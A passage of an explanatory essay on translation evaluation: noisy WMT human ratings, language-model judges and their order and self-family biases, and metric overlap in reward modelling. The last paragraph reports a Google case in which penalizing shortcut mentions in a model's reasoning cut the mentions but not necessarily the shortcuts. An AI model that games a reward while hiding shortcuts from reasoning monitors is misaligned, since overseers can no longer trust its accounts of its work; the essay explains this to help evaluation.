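Human ratings can be wrong too. When several WMT25 annotators rated the same texts, their scores correlated at 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for English–Chinese. Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead over Gemini in Chinese is therefore less certain than its failure in Egyptian Arabic.

A researcher who reviewed the English–Serbian ratings found that annotators had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. Some had marked every word as wrong when a system used the Latin alphabet instead of the requested Cyrillic. When the researcher re-annotated 40 documents, Gemini still ranked first, but some systems in the middle changed places.

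The Tencent Hunyuan Team measured the noise more directly in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a later translation model. Ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. Averaging over many texts removes much of this noise, as it did in the simulated ratings of Nguyen and colleagues, but it doesn't remove a habit that raters share, such as penalizing an alphabet.

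### Language models as judges

For the 2026 evaluation, WMT26, some teams replaced learned metrics with language-model judges. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, first tested both on the human ratings from WMT25. They had each method rank eight translations of each text, then compared its ranking with the human ranking using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order as the human ranking minus the share in the opposite order.

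| Method | English–Chinese | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned metric (a version of CometKiwi) | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, comparing pairs | 16.7% | 22.4% |
| Best language-model judge | 23.1% | 30.8% |

The learned metrics were barely better than chance. They could still be useful for comparing a good system with a poor one, but these systems were mostly strong, and several had been trained on such metrics or used them to select outputs. The metrics had also been trained mainly on single sentences, and these texts were whole paragraphs. Even the best judges were far from perfect, though noise in the human ratings limits how high any method could score.

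The judges' verdicts could depend on the order of the two translations. On English–Chinese, reversing the order changed Gemini-2.5-Flash's verdict in 51% of comparisons and the newer Gemini-3.5-Flash's in about 13%. The team therefore ran every comparison in both orders.

For its WMT26 entry, the team had Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate a text and revise the result seven times. Gemini-3.5-Flash then picked the best version from each model and chose between those two. This involved no training, but it still optimized for the preferences of Gemini-3.5-Flash, which had written half of the candidates. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to favor outputs from their own family. The team did not test whether this affected the selections.

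*Hy-MT3* quotes figures from the WMT26 comparison of metrics that indicate how much the position of learned metrics has changed. The table shows how well each method matched human judges in ranking whole systems, averaged over eight language pairs.

| Method | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash as judge | 0.924 |
| ChrF | 0.890 |
| spBLEU, a version of BLEU | 0.885 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.862 |
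| XCOMET | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi (2022), without references | 0.724 |

A version of BLEU did better than the metrics meant to replace it. This may be because developers now optimize learned metrics much more heavily than overlap scores, so the newer metrics have lost more of their value for evaluation. The choice of languages and the quality of the references could also have contributed, and the figures don't separate these causes. For scoring individual passages, the 2022 version of COMET was still slightly ahead of both overlap scores.

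### The same problem in language model development

Developers of general language models often rely on judges too, because most of their tasks have no single right answer. If one language model supplies the reward and a similar one judges the result, the evaluation has the same weakness as testing a COMET-trained system with BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues expect RLHF may suffer from a form of metric bias, because reward models and evaluation metrics learn from similar human judgments.

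In *Hy-MT3*, the ranking of models changed with the judge. The Tencent team scores translations mainly with its own tool, TransRubric, which averages judgments from two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a version of Qwen3.5. Among models that reason before translating, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two judges, had the highest average at 94.1, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 91.8. When a model from OpenAI graded the translations instead, Claude came first with 83.3 and DeepSeek fourth with 82.7. DeepSeek's judgments may have been biased toward its own style, or its translations may have been better. A human evaluation of the same outputs could have settled this, but the team's general comparison used only automatic judges.

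A measure can also stop being useful when training changes what a model writes about its work. In October 2026, Google described a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts applied to a model's written reasoning. The reasoning then mentioned shortcuts less often, but this did not show that the model took fewer of them. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 30 of 100 tasks and mentions them in 20. If training reduces the mentions to 5, a developer who counts only mentions would measure a 75% improvement, even if the model still takes all 30 shortcuts. The developer has to check the work itself to learn whether the model takes fewer shortcuts, much as Google's translation researchers had to ask readers.
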